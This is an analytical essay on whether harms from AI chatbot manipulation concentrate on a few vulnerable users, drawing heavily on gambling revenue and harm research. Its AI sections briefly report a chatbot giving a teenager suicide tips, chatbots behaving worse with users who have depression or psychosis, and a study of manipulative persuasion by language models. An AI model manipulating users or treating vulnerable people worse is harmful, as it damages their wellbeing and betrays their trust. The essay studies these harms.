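# Do the harms of AI manipulation fall mainly on a small, vulnerable group of users?

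## What does it mean for harm to be concentrated in a few users?

Concentrated harm falls mostly on a small share of a product's users. In gambling, the textbook case, betting firms and casinos earn most of their revenue from a small share of customers, among whom people with gambling problems are over-represented. Harm from chatbots could also be concentrated, because they can talk people into things and keep them company for hours a day. Most users may be unharmed or better off while a few are badly hurt, in which case a chatbot could look safe on average even though it ruins some people's lives.

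Some individual cases are severe. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a chatbot law named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. His death shows how bad the harm can be, but not how often such harm happens or whether anyone could have known that he was at greater risk than other users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, lists a teenager's suicide alongside milder harms, a professional's short-term psychosis and users becoming slightly more isolated from their families. Slight isolation does less harm to each person but could affect many more people, so the list doesn't show which of the three causes the most harm overall.

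In a statement quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), Zhang Qiyang, first author of a September 2026 paper on AI companions in *Nature Human Behaviour*, asks which people gain from the technology, which people run the risks, and why the results are "so unevenly distributed". Zhang thinks it's a mistake to ask instead whether the technology is good or bad. That seems right, but the wording assumes that the results are uneven, which still needs checking.

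### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls harm "concentrated" could mean any of these:

1. Severe harm is rare.
2. Most of the total harm falls on a few people.
3. The people worst hit were identifiably vulnerable beforehand.
4. The seller's revenue depends on the people worst hit.

None of these four claims follows from any of the others. They are easy to mistake for one claim because all four would hold if a few fragile people used a product far too much, were badly harmed by it, and spent the money that kept the firm in business. Suppose four products have 1,000 users each, and every user's harm can be scored in points, with 10 or more counting as severe.

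| Product | Harm | Who they are and what they pay | The one true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 users suffer 100 points each; 995 suffer 2 each | The 5 looked like everyone else; all pay the same fee | 1: severe harm is rare |
| B | 10 suffer 500 each; 200 suffer 10 each; 790 suffer none | The 10 looked like everyone else; all pay the same fee | 2: a few people carry most of the harm |
| C | 300 suffer 10 each; 700 suffer 5 each | The 300 all had depression when they signed up, and the 700 did not; all pay the same fee | 3: the worst hit were identifiable |
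| D | The same as C | Nobody could have picked out the 300, but they pay £40 a month and the rest pay £5 | 4: revenue depends on the worst hit |

Product A severely harms one user in 200, and those five people account for 500 of the 2,490 points of harm, or 20%. Preventing every severe case would leave the other 80%. Severe harm is not rare with product B, which severely harms 210 people, but ten of them account for 71% of the total harm. With product C, a doctor could have identified the people who would fare worst, but the other 700 users suffer more harm in total (3,500 points against 3,000). With product D, the 300 worst-hit users account for £12,000 of the £15,500 monthly revenue, about 77%, but no screening at sign-up would have identified them.

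Real products are less clear-cut, and the third claim especially is a matter of degree. Suppose ten users in 1,000 suffer severe harm, and eight of the ten had a history of depression, as did 192 users who turn out fine. A firm that wanted to show a helpline number to everyone with that history would probably call the harm foreseeable, but a firm considering barring them all from the product might reasonably disagree.

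Evidence has to match the claim it is used to support. If a company's records show that 5% of customers supply most of its revenue, that is relevant to the fourth claim, but only if there is also evidence that those customers are the ones harmed.

### How to measure concentration

The second and fourth claims are about shares of a total, so they need a measure. A *top share* is the percentage of the total that comes from a given top fraction of users. Suppose an app has ten users whose monthly spending is £1, £1, £1, £2, £2, £3, £5, £10, £25 and £50, which adds up to £100. The top 10%, which is one person, accounts for 50% of the spending, and the top 20% accounts for 75%. The bottom half accounts for 7%.

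The *Lorenz curve* shows this information for every slice at once. It ranks users from the lowest spender to the highest and plots the cumulative share of spending against the cumulative share of users. For these ten users, the curve is at 7% after the fifth user, 25% after the eighth, 50% after the ninth and 100% after the last. If everyone had spent £10, it would be a straight diagonal. The more spending is concentrated in a few users, the further the curve falls below that line.

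The *Gini coefficient* measures the sag. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under this curve is 0.168, so the Gini is (0.5 − 0.168) / 0.5, or about 0.66. Zero means that everyone has an equal share, and 1 means that one person accounts for everything (with only ten people, the maximum is 0.9). An "80/20" market, where a fifth of the customers make four fifths of the purchases, has a Gini of around 0.6. *Heavy spenders in digital games*, a study of adolescents, found a Gini of 0.854 for spending inside games and cites 0.879 for gambling in Germany.

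A single number like the Gini coefficient leaves out much of how spending is distributed. Suppose that in one group of ten, four users pay £25 each and six pay nothing, while in another, one user pays £70 and the other nine pay about £3.33 each. Both groups have a Gini of 0.6, but no user supplies more than 25% of the money in the first group, while one user supplies 70% in the second.

The Gini also doesn't measure how much customers spend. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, compare a product on which 1,000 customers each spend £2 a week with one on which 1,000 customers each spend £200. Both have a Gini of zero, but only the second would worry a regulator. Similarly, a chatbot that hurt all its users badly and equally would have a harm Gini of zero, so low concentration doesn't by itself mean that users suffer little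 harm.

Some gamblers win, which further complicates measures of concentration. An operator's *turnover* is the total that customers stake, and its *net revenue* is what it keeps after paying winnings. Because the losers' losses have to cover the winners' gains, the biggest losers can supply more than 100% of net revenue, and the Gini can exceed 1. Forrest and McHale avoid this problem by ranking customers by turnover and then calculating the share of net revenue that comes from the top of that ranking. Totalling the effects of a chatbot raises the same problem, since some users benefit. If the benefits are subtracted from the harms, the few worst-off users may account for several times the remainder, but counting only the harms ignores the good the product does.

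A deeper difficulty is that harm has no common unit. To add a psychotic episode to a thousand slightly lonelier evenings, someone has to decide how many of those evenings the episode is worth, and that decision can by itself determine whether harm looks concentrated. If each of the five severe cases in product A is scored at 1,000 points instead of 100, the share of harm in the tail (the few users at the extreme of the harm distribution) rises from 20% to 72%, even though nothing has changed for any user.

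### Manipulation, companions and vulnerability

*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than giving them reasons. This is close to the philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses alongside competing definitions. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which leaves out nagging and guilt trips because they are manipulative but hard to miss. Others treat it as a kind of trickery, which explains guilt trips (they trick people into feeling more guilt than they should) but doesn't easily explain nagging and peer pressure. Rudinow's two-part definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what deceiving people and exploiting their weaknesses have in common.

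Manipulation can exploit common weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that ordinary patients are more willing to accept an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Since manipulation can work on people nobody would call vulnerable, we need evidence to determine whether its harms are concentrated in a few users.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. It defines rational persuasion as offering facts and arguments that the person can scrutinise, and manipulation as bypassing the person's reasoning. The study distinguishes two harms. *Process harm* is the wrong done by the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. If a model tries the same manipulative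 tactics on every user, they all suffer process harm, even if outcome harm is concentrated in a few.

A *companion chatbot* is one that people use, or that a company designs, for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) emphasizes a persistent character and a continuing relationship, which an assistant that just answers a question doesn't have. The legal definition in *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (State of California, 2025) is wider. It covers systems with human-like responses that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and exempts customer-service bots, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The word "capable" matters because a general assistant becomes a companion as soon as a lonely person treats it as one. A companion can also harm someone without manipulating them. For example,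 a person might drift away from friends just because the chatbot is pleasant and always available.

*Vulnerability* is a trait or circumstance that makes a person more likely to be harmed by the same exposure. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, lists children, grieving people, the socially isolated and people with psychological disorders or cognitive limitations, and argues that they share a susceptibility rather than an identity. Some of these conditions last for life, but grief usually eases, and almost everyone goes through it at some point. Heavy use may also create a vulnerability, for instance when months of daily conversation replace time with friends who would have noticed that something was wrong. This matters for the third claim because a questionnaire at sign-up could detect a lasting condition but would miss a later bereavement or a dependence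 that begins with the product.

### Why gambling is the usual comparison

Gambling is a useful example mainly because researchers have been measuring it for decades. Their standard questionnaire is the *Problem Gambling Severity Index* (PGSI), which dates from 2001. It has nine questions, each scored from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), for a total between 0 and 27. According to *One size does not fit all*, a study of gambling loss limits, five of the questions concern behaviour, such as betting more than one can afford to lose, and four concern consequences, such as financial trouble at home. The total places a gambler in one of four groups. The shares below come from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* for 2025.

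| PGSI group | Score | What the score means | Share of past-year gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-problem | 0 | Reports none of the nine signs | about 77% |
| Low risk | 1–2 | Unlikely to have suffered adverse consequences | 13.2% |
| Moderate risk | 3–7 | May or may not have suffered them | 5.9% |
| Problem gambling | 8 or more | Has suffered them, and may have lost control | 4.0% |

The two middle groups outnumber the problem group almost five to one, so most cases of a harm can come from people at low risk. This is called the prevention paradox. The Gambling Commission's *Measuring the adverse consequences from gambling* reports the criticism that the index mixes what gamblers do with what happens to them and largely leaves out their families. The Commission now asks separately about severe consequences such as relationship breakdown, violence and crime, and 2.7% of past-year gamblers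 report at least one from their own gambling.

Online gambling also leaves a record of every transaction. Forrest and McHale obtained a year of data on about 140,000 British accounts at seven operators, and *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* uses Norwegian account records to compare 14 gambling products. Such records are far more accurate than memory. In an Australian study that Forrest and McHale cite, researchers asked 514 customers of a betting site how much they had won or lost over the previous thirty days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. But account data don't clearly show who has a gambling problem. Surveys record this, but few datasets cover both gambling problems and actual spending.

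Betting apps and chatbots are also similar in that people use them repeatedly and both respond to what the user does. A casino may send free spins to its loyal players, and a companion chatbot remembers yesterday's conversation.

But chatbots differ greatly from gambling. A gambler's loss is the operator's revenue, so the financial harm nearly equals the operator's income. A chatbot user may pay nothing, or a flat monthly fee, and the harm may be to friendships, beliefs or physical safety. A slot machine also gives every player the same odds, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for the person it is talking to. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that chatbots behaved worse with simulated users who had depression, mania or psychosis than with simulated healthy adults. If the same is true of real users, vulnerable people don't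 have the same exposure as everyone else, because chatbots behave worse with them.

Gambling addiction is also better established than chatbot addiction. Baxter, Hilbrecht and Wheaton (2019), in *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments*, note that gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction in DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, summarises a review of 12 studies that did not find enough evidence to call people's bonds with robots and chatbots a distinct behavioural addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses the word "addiction", but draws its cases from Reddit discussions, partly because such cases are still relatively rare.

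Chatbots do make it easy for researchers to run experiments. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant or to one of two manipulative ones. They first screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was the right thing to do, but it excluded many of the people the third claim is about.

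## How much gambling revenue comes from a few customers, and do they have gambling problems?

Online gambling companies earn most of their revenue from a few per cent of their customers. The best evidence is the companies' own records, which outsiders rarely see. Forrest and McHale obtained British records covering 139,152 accounts for the year to June 2019. The seven operators that supplied them made up 85.5% of Britain's regulated online betting market and 37.5% of its online gaming market (slots, casino games and bingo).

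Forrest and McHale (2022), in *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2*, chose the accounts themselves, so the companies couldn't pick flattering ones. They asked each of the seven companies for 20,000 accounts and deliberately over-sampled frequent gamblers. People who had gambled on more than 100 days made up 35% of the sample, because a simple random sample would have included too few of them to study. The researchers then weighted the accounts to correct for this, so the results represent all 10.23 million accounts at those companies.

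The 1% of accounts with the highest total stakes supplied 37.4% of net revenue, the top 5% supplied 66.9%, and the top 20% supplied 89.2%. The bottom half supplied 0.51%. The average account lost about £275 over the year. Given these shares, that works out at an average of roughly £10,300 per account in the top 1% and £2.80 per account in the bottom half.

The pattern holds for every product, though to different degrees:

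| Product | Net revenue from top 1% | From top 5% | From top 20% | Yearly stakes needed to enter the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gambling | 37.4% | 66.9% | 89.2% | £70,176 |
| Bingo | 34.2% | 61.4% | 82.8% | £3,399 |
| Sports betting | 34.9% | 64.8% | 87.8% | £19,629 |
| Slots | 40.7% | 69.9% | 90.4% | £89,408 |
| Live casino | 43.7% | 73.8% | 91.6% | £72,865 |
| Horse and dog racing | 52.3% | 77.7% | 91.0% | £20,060 |
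| Virtual casino | 59.8% | 81.7% | 93.7% | £65,743 |

The last column shows how much a customer has to stake to be in the top 1%, which is about £65 a week for bingo and about £1,700 a week for slots. Someone staking £1,700 a week is obviously at risk of losing a house, but the bingo figure shows that a customer can be in the top 1% without such an obvious risk.

Horse racing itself also depends on heavy spenders. The top 1% of horse-racing bettors at these companies, about 60,000 people, lost £4,199 each on average and supplied more than half of the companies' revenue from horse racing. British bookmakers pay roughly 10% of their net revenue from British racing into a levy that mainly supports prize money.

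Gambling's 89% is high compared with other businesses. McCarthy and Winer, whose study Forrest and McHale cite, looked at 339 American companies and found that the top 20% of customers supplied 67% of turnover on average. Gambling would look only slightly unusual by marketing's 80/20 rule of thumb, but that rule seems to overstate how much ordinary businesses rely on their top customers.

A high share of spending from a few customers isn't good evidence of addiction, though. Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers*, cite a Canadian survey in which the heaviest-drinking fifth of drinkers consumed 72% of the alcohol. That share is close to the figure for ordinary convenience-store goods, even though alcohol is addictive. They suggest that the body limits how much a person can drink in one session, whereas nothing comparable stops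 a gambler who still has money.

### Why top shares from different studies rarely match

Studies of gambling often report shares of revenue from the top customers that aren't comparable with one another. One reason is that some customers win, which can push the top customers' share above 100%. *Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling* (Deng, Lesch and Clark, 2021) describes a hypothetical casino where the top 20% of customers lose $100 in total, the other losers lose $20 and the winners take home $30. The casino keeps $90, so the top 20% supply 111% of its revenue.

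Deng and colleagues avoid this absurdity by counting every winner's losses as zero. Forrest and McHale object that this leaves out important customers. A heavy gambler who hits a jackpot this year will probably lose next year, and the casino wants to keep them. Counting such people as zero makes the revenue seem to depend on fewer customers than it does. Forrest and McHale instead rank people by how much they stake, which keeps these gamblers in the count.

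The top 1% of British accounts placed 57.7% of the stakes but supplied only 37.4% of the revenue, because heavy gamblers lose less of each pound they stake. Some of them are probably better at betting. They may also choose games that pay out more, or get more free spins from operators that want to keep them. Gambling will therefore look more concentrated in a study of stakes than in a study of losses.

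The measured concentration also depends on the length of the study. Deng and colleagues had a year of data on 30,902 customers of the provincial online casino in British Columbia. In the first month, the top 20% of customers placed about 80% of the bets. Over the full year, the top 20% placed 91.8%. The top 20%'s share of net losses also rose, from about 81% to 89.9%.

This happened partly because heavy customers were more likely to keep playing, while many light customers played only briefly. Someone who tries the casino once in March accounts for a smaller share of the year's losses than of March's. About 80% of the first month's top customers were still playing after a year, compared with about 60% of the rest, and new people kept arriving. When the researchers followed only the people who had gambled in the first month, the top 20% accounted for about 81% of losses, regardless of the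 length of the period measured.

The British data also show that a Gini coefficient is a poor guide to how much people spend. The coefficients for betting and gaming are almost identical (0.873 and 0.882), but a customer had to stake about £30,000 to be in the top 1% for betting and about £117,000 to be in the top 1% for gaming.

*Concentration of gambling spending by product type* covers a random 2% of the 2019 customers of Norway's state operator, Norsk Tipping. Of the operator's 14 games, the two with the highest average losses were Multix and Belago, gaming machines found in places like kiosks and bingo halls. On both machines, the top 1% of players accounted for less than 6% of the losses, a lower share than for any of the other 12 games. Losses look evenly spread because the operator caps how much each player can lose on each machine per month, and the heaviest players all hit the cap.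 On Multix the cap was 2,700 kroner, and the biggest loser in the sample lost 32,400 kroner over the year, exactly twelve times that amount. A regulator therefore couldn't judge how safe these games are from the top 1%'s share alone.

Across all of Norsk Tipping's games, the top 1% accounted for 17.9% of losses and the top 5% for 39.5%, which is far less than in Britain. That may be partly down to an overall loss cap of 20,000 kroner a month, but the Norwegian figures also include lotteries, which nine customers in ten play and on which few people lose very much. (Keno, a lottery with a draw every day, is an exception. Its top 1% accounted for 38.3% of losses.)

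Finally, one person can have accounts with several gambling companies. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examined bank transactions from 650,502 British gamblers in 2022 and found that the median gambler paid two gambling merchants. Someone who loses £1,000 with each of five companies appears in account records as five fairly ordinary customers. If heavy gamblers are more likely to spread their money around, which seems plausible, revenue comes from even fewer people than the account figures suggest.

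### Newer records from six countries

The British data are now more than seven years old. In *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) analysed data on all 926,086 people who gambled on 15 websites in October 2025, in the United States, Ontario, Britain, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands.

| Place | Money staked by the top 20% | Money deposited by the top 20% |
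|---|---|---|
| United States | 95% | 90% |
| Ontario | 94% | 90% |
| Spain | 91% | 79% |
| Britain | 88% | 79% |
| Germany | 86% | 73% |
| Netherlands | 79% | 71% |

These are shares of stakes and deposits. Shares of net revenue would have been more useful, but at least in the American data, a handful of jackpots made them meaningless. The ten luckiest American players won between €630,000 and €11.1 million each. Because of these wins, the average American player lost almost nothing on €11,165 of stakes in the month, which is unusual for American casinos.

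Auer and Griffiths note that their British figure of 88% is in line with Forrest and McHale's 89.2%, but the first is a share of stakes over a month and the second is a share of revenue over a year. Forrest and McHale's figure for stakes is 96.2%. From Deng and colleagues' work, we would expect a lower figure over a shorter period, so the gap between 88% and 96.2% isn't much evidence that British gambling has become less concentrated since 2019.

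The two places with the loosest rules have the highest shares, and the Netherlands and Germany, which limit monthly deposits, have the lowest. Six places are too few to show that the limits cause the difference, and the websites weren't a random sample. But the data show the same basic pattern under very different laws.

### Do the biggest spenders have gambling problems?

A company can depend heavily on a few customers without harming any of them, since they may be rich people with an expensive hobby. Account records aren't enough to tell whether these customers are being harmed, so researchers have mostly relied on surveys in which people report both what they spend and whether gambling causes them problems.

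Fiedler and colleagues combined three such surveys, from France, Québec and Germany. They counted everyone with a PGSI score of 3 or more as a problem gambler, which merges the PGSI's moderate-risk and problem groups. The German survey used psychiatric criteria instead, with a similar cut-off. In France, these people were 4.8% of gamblers but accounted for 40.2% of spending. People who scored 8 or more spent €13,424 a year on average, compared with €430 for those who scored below 3.

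The share varies widely between games. In Québec, problem gamblers by this definition supplied 76.3% of the spending on slot machines and 10.5% of the spending on lotteries. They supplied 58.5% of the spending on sports betting in France but only 16% in Québec. Either sports betting works very differently in the two places, or the numbers are unreliable.

In *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022) asked similar questions of British people who bet on sports at least monthly. In total, 3,865 people described their gambling in the three months before the pandemic, and 2,980 of them also described August to October 2020. The group scoring 3 or more stayed about the same size, but its share of total stakes rose from 28.5% to 43.5%. Its share of online casino stakes was about 90% in both periods.

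A few people can strongly affect results like these. Between the two surveys, low-risk bettors' average stakes on online horse and dog racing fell from £773 to £117, while their median stayed at £40. The typical low-risk bettor staked the same amount, and the average fell because a handful of people who bet very large sums stopped, left the survey or moved to another risk group. One person also had a large effect on the casino figure. The 403 casino players in the first survey staked about £236,000 in total, and one of them reported at least £100,000. When Wardle and colleagues dropped such cases, the dependence on people with high scores weakened but mostly remained.

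A 2024 study by Gemini Research for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services classed 1.8% of the state's adults as problem gamblers and estimated that they account for 21.5% of spending on all legal gambling. Their estimated share is 12.4% for lotteries, 21.4% for online casinos, 36.6% for physical casinos and 51.0% for sports betting.

The sports-betting figure is the one people quote, usually as "2% of people provide half the revenue". This is a bit misleading because the 1.8% is a share of all adults, including those who never bet on sports. It would be more natural to compare half the revenue with the share of sports bettors who have a gambling problem, which is surely higher than 1.8%. The study also estimates that problem gamblers spend about $400 million a year in total, by applying 21.5% to all of the state's gambling revenue. But visitors from other states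 supply about half of Connecticut's casino revenue, and the survey covered only residents.

All these figures depend on what gamblers said they spent. Volberg, one of the Connecticut researchers, told CT Mirror (2024) that the method compares what everybody says they spend with what problem gamblers say they spend.

| Study | Who counts | Size of the group | Share of reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
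| Fiedler and colleagues, France | PGSI 3 or more | 4.8% of gamblers | 40.2% |
| The same, Québec | PGSI 3 or more | 2.7% of gamblers | 30.6% |
| The same, Germany | 3 or more psychiatric criteria | 4.6% of gamblers | 32.0% |
| Wardle and colleagues, Britain | PGSI 3 or more | 13.1%, then 14.1% of regular sports bettors | 28.5%, then 43.5% |
| Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services | Problem gamblers | 1.8% of adults | 21.5% |
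| The same | Problem and at-risk gamblers | 6.7% of adults | 70.6% |

The share of revenue depends more on how the group is defined than on the country. In Connecticut, problem gamblers supply 21.5% of revenue, but the share rises to 70.6% when at-risk gamblers are included. In France, gamblers who scored 8 or more supplied 16.6% of spending, and the moderate-risk group supplied another 23.6%. Wardle and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Landman Economics that 20% of British online gambling profits come from problem gamblers and another 17% from moderate-risk gamblers.

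People often treat problem gamblers and at-risk gamblers as one group. Connecticut Public's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports on a study by UMass Amherst researchers, who attributed 90% of the revenue to problem *or at-risk* gamblers. The headline leaves out the at-risk gamblers, who may not have suffered any harm, so it is a much stronger claim than the finding.

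*betr sportsbook used just 20 vip gamblers for over half of revenue*, an article on a campaign website, cites a World Health Organization figure that people who gamble "at harmful levels" generate around 60% of the world's gambling losses. This figure needs the same care. It is higher than every estimate in the table except the broadest one from Connecticut, so it's believable only if "harmful levels" includes many people at moderate risk. It also has to be extrapolated from surveys like these, because nobody has records that combine the losses of the world's gamblers with a test of whether gambling harms them.

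### How strong is the link?

Surveys measure gambling spending poorly. Hardly any of the Australian bettors mentioned earlier could say accurately how much they had won or lost over the past month. The German survey asked for a whole year's wins and losses, and the French and Québec surveys calculated yearly totals from what people said they usually spend on one occasion, which multiplies any error in the answer. If everyone were wrong by the same proportion, the shares would still be correct. But *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* notes that heavy gamblers typically underestimate their losses and that surveys probably miss many of them, which would make the true share from problem gamblers higher than reported.

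Other errors make the share of revenue from people with gambling problems look too large. Wardle and colleagues' figures are probably closer to stakes than to losses, and heavy gamblers lose less of each pound they stake. If people with high scores placed 43.5% of the stakes, they may well have supplied a smaller share of the revenue. The samples of people with serious problems are also tiny. The Québec survey interviewed 12,008 people and found only 38 with a score of 8 or more. Its estimate that such people account for a fifth of the province's gambling spending is based on those 38.

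Researchers can avoid relying on gamblers' memories by looking for signs of gambling problems in account records. Deng and colleagues used voluntary self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask to be barred from gambling for a set period, as such a sign. About three quarters of people who exclude themselves show signs of disordered gambling on a questionnaire. Among the top 20% of customers by losses, 16.3% had excluded themselves at some point, compared with 5.9% of other customers.

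That difference makes it hard to argue that big losers are all happy and rich. But about 84% of the top customers had never excluded themselves, and the bottom 80% contained 59% of all self-excluders because it is such a large group. Some of them may be in the bottom 80% because they stopped gambling, since a person who bars themselves in November doesn't lose much by the following September. Self-exclusion is also a crude test because many people with gambling problems never ask for help.

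In an earlier study described by Deng and colleagues, Tom and colleagues surveyed customers of the European betting site bwin. Of the small group who supplied most of the revenue, 53% showed signs of disordered gambling, compared with 26% of the rest. However, only 2% of invited customers replied. People with gambling problems were probably more likely to reply, since it would be surprising if more than a quarter of a betting site's ordinary customers had a disorder.

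A British account needed only £1,389 in stakes over a year, or about £115 a month, to rank in the top 20%. Operators keep 8.7% of betting stakes and 4.2% of gaming stakes on average, so someone at that threshold would have lost around £100 over the year. They might be losing far more on other websites, but nothing in the record suggests it. The 89% share supplied by the top 20% is therefore weak evidence about problem gambling, because that group includes many people who barely gamble.

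The top 1%, though, all staked more than £70,000, in a country where the median household had £29,400 a year to spend. Even spending this heavy doesn't prove harm. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which Dowling and colleagues worked out limits for safer gambling and found that only 7 to 12% of the people who exceeded them were harmed. The top 1% spend far more than those limits, and the risk surely rises with the amount, but no one has shown by how much.

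The evidence is thin, but it mostly suggests that wealth doesn't explain why some people spend so much more on gambling than others. Fiedler and colleagues cite Canadian data in which the richest fifth of households spent $536 a year on gambling and the poorest fifth spent $296. That difference of less than two to one explains little of why some people spend thirty times as much as others. In Connecticut, 5.1% of gamblers accounted for 75% of all spending. Of these heavy spenders, 29.9% had household incomes of $120,000 or more, about the same as the 28.7% among all gamblers. They were also less educated than other gamblers, with half having no more than a high-school education.

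Problem gambling doesn't fully explain why spending is so concentrated either. Fiedler and colleagues argue that it is the main reason, because across 12 combinations of game and place, games with more concentrated spending (higher Gini coefficients) also got a larger share of their revenue from problem gamblers (a correlation of 0.73). But 12 data points is a small sample, and there was no significant correlation within France or Québec alone.

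Their own data allow a more direct test. If problem gamblers were the main cause of the concentration, spending would be much more equal among everyone else, but it is only slightly more equal. In France, the Gini coefficient falls from 83.9% among all gamblers to 80.3% among those scoring below 3. It falls from 87.9% to 86.4% in Germany and from 80.2% to 74.5% in Québec. So without customers who have a notable gambling problem, the industry would be smaller but would still get most of its money from a few people.

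Spending is very unequal among gamblers in financial trouble, as it is among people with no gambling problem. *Gambling among indebted individuals* uses bank records to study about 13,000 gamblers, all of them in debt. The median person deposited €2,009 in gambling accounts over a year, while the top 5% lost an average of €77,422 each and accounted for 53.9% of the group's losses. So you can't tell from a skewed distribution alone whether the customers are in financial trouble or have no gambling problem.

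There is strong evidence that online gambling companies depend on a small share of customers. It comes from actual transactions, and the finding has held up in several countries and over many years. The claim that these customers have gambling problems is partly true and has only been roughly measured. A sensible guess is that people with a PGSI score of 3 or more supply between 30% and 45% of gambling spending overall, with much higher shares for casino games and machines and much lower ones for lotteries. That would be several times their share of customers, but more than half of the money would still come from people who don't have a gambling problem according to the questionnaire.

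### VIP customers

An operator can see which customers spend the most, so it can target them without a diagnosis of problem gambling. Many operators have given these customers VIP status, with perks to keep them playing. The most extreme claim about such customers comes from the bookmaker PointsBet, which alleged that its rival Betr got over half of its revenue from 20 VIPs, according to *betr sportsbook used just 20 vip gamblers for over half of revenue*. PointsBet is not a neutral source, so its claim should be treated with some caution.

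Britain's experience after 2019 is more informative. According to Forrest and McHale, the Gambling Commission brought in rules to discourage operators from using VIP status as an incentive. It also fined companies £188 million between 2017 and March 2023, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts. The largest operators then began to reduce their business with their highest-spending customers. One said that the share of its income from "high spending customers" had fallen from 19% to 5% in three years, though it didn't say how much spending counts as high.

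During this period, the large operators' revenue fell by about 16%, even though they had more active accounts and took more bets. The Commission attributed the fall to the companies' decision to withdraw from what they saw as higher-risk staking and losses. So far it seems that gambling companies can't replace their biggest spenders with a larger number of casual ones, and this is about as close as anyone has come to an experiment on the question.

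The companies may know more than they have published about how many of those big spenders had gambling problems. Wardle and colleagues report that the Commission has asked operators to estimate how much of their revenue comes from people with gambling problems. The Commission treats the answers as commercially confidential.

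## Is gambling harm as concentrated as gambling revenue?

The worst gambling harm falls mostly on people with gambling problems, but it's much less clear that most of the total harm does. Lower-risk gamblers are so numerous that their milder harms could add up to more. Published estimates of the share of total harm that falls on problem gamblers (people who score 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index) range from about 15% to about half. Much of the disagreement is about how much mild harms should count.

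### The prevention paradox

The prevention paradox goes back to a 1981 article on heart disease by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. Suppose 40 gamblers in 1,000 have a 50% chance of falling behind on their rent because of gambling, and the other 960 have a 5% chance. The 40 are ten times as likely to fall behind, but they account for only 20 of the 68 expected cases. A treatment programme that worked perfectly for them would not prevent the other 48.

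The prevention paradox is that a measure aimed at everyone can prevent the most cases while making no difference to nearly everyone it covers, so few people have a reason to support it (Browne and Rockloff, 2017, *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*). In the rent example, 912 of the 960 would have paid on time anyway.

Browne and Rockloff have done much of the work applying this idea to gambling. For *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (2018), they asked 1,524 Australian gamblers about 72 harms and weighted the answers to match the state of Victoria. For most of the harms, more cases occurred outside the problem-gambling group than inside it, including some serious ones such as losing a job, separating from a partner and suffering domestic violence. The exceptions were some of the rarest and most severe harms.

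Hwang, So and colleagues (2024), in *National burden of gambling in Japan*, used a translated version of the list with 3,063 Japanese gamblers and scaled the answers up to the country's 39 million. The problem group's share depends heavily on which harm you pick:

| Harm from gambling in 2019 | Estimated number of people | Share who were problem gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced savings | 3,339,000 | 10.1% |
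| Regret about gambling | 805,900 | 21.7% |
| Less spending on food, medicine or healthcare | 146,100 | 45.6% |
| Separation or the end of a relationship | 79,100 | 72.1% |
| Attempted suicide | 19,900 | 90.9% |
| Loss of a job | 47,700 | 100% |

Problem gamblers were 1.5% of Japan's gamblers and reported 9.1 harms each on average, while people with a PGSI score of 0 reported 0.3. If we multiply each group's average by its size, problem gamblers account for about 23% of all reported harms. Harm is therefore very concentrated by ordinary standards, but more than three quarters of it falls on other gamblers.

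The figures for rare harms are unreliable, however. Hwang and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the people whom gambling bankrupted had a PGSI score of 0. This is odd because someone who went bankrupt from gambling would presumably answer yes to at least one of the nine questions. They suggest that some of these people were suffering from gambling in earlier years. Another likely reason is that a few respondents represent many people. The same estimate, 19,500 gamblers with a score of 0, appears for 11 harms, from petty theft to emergency medical treatment, probably because a single respondent reported all 11.

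*Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* (Raybould, Larkin and Tunney, 2021) reviewed 59 studies and found a similar division. Mild harms were spread across all the risk groups, while severe harms were repeatedly more common in the highest-risk group. The 59 studies include Browne and Rockloff's, so the review isn't fully independent support.

### How to add up different harms

Counting cases gives a suicide attempt the same weight as a drop in savings. Health economists address this with *health utility*, a scale on which 1 is full health and 0 is a state no better than death. A loss of 0.2 is twice as bad as a loss of 0.1, meaning a typical person would give up twice as much time alive to avoid it.

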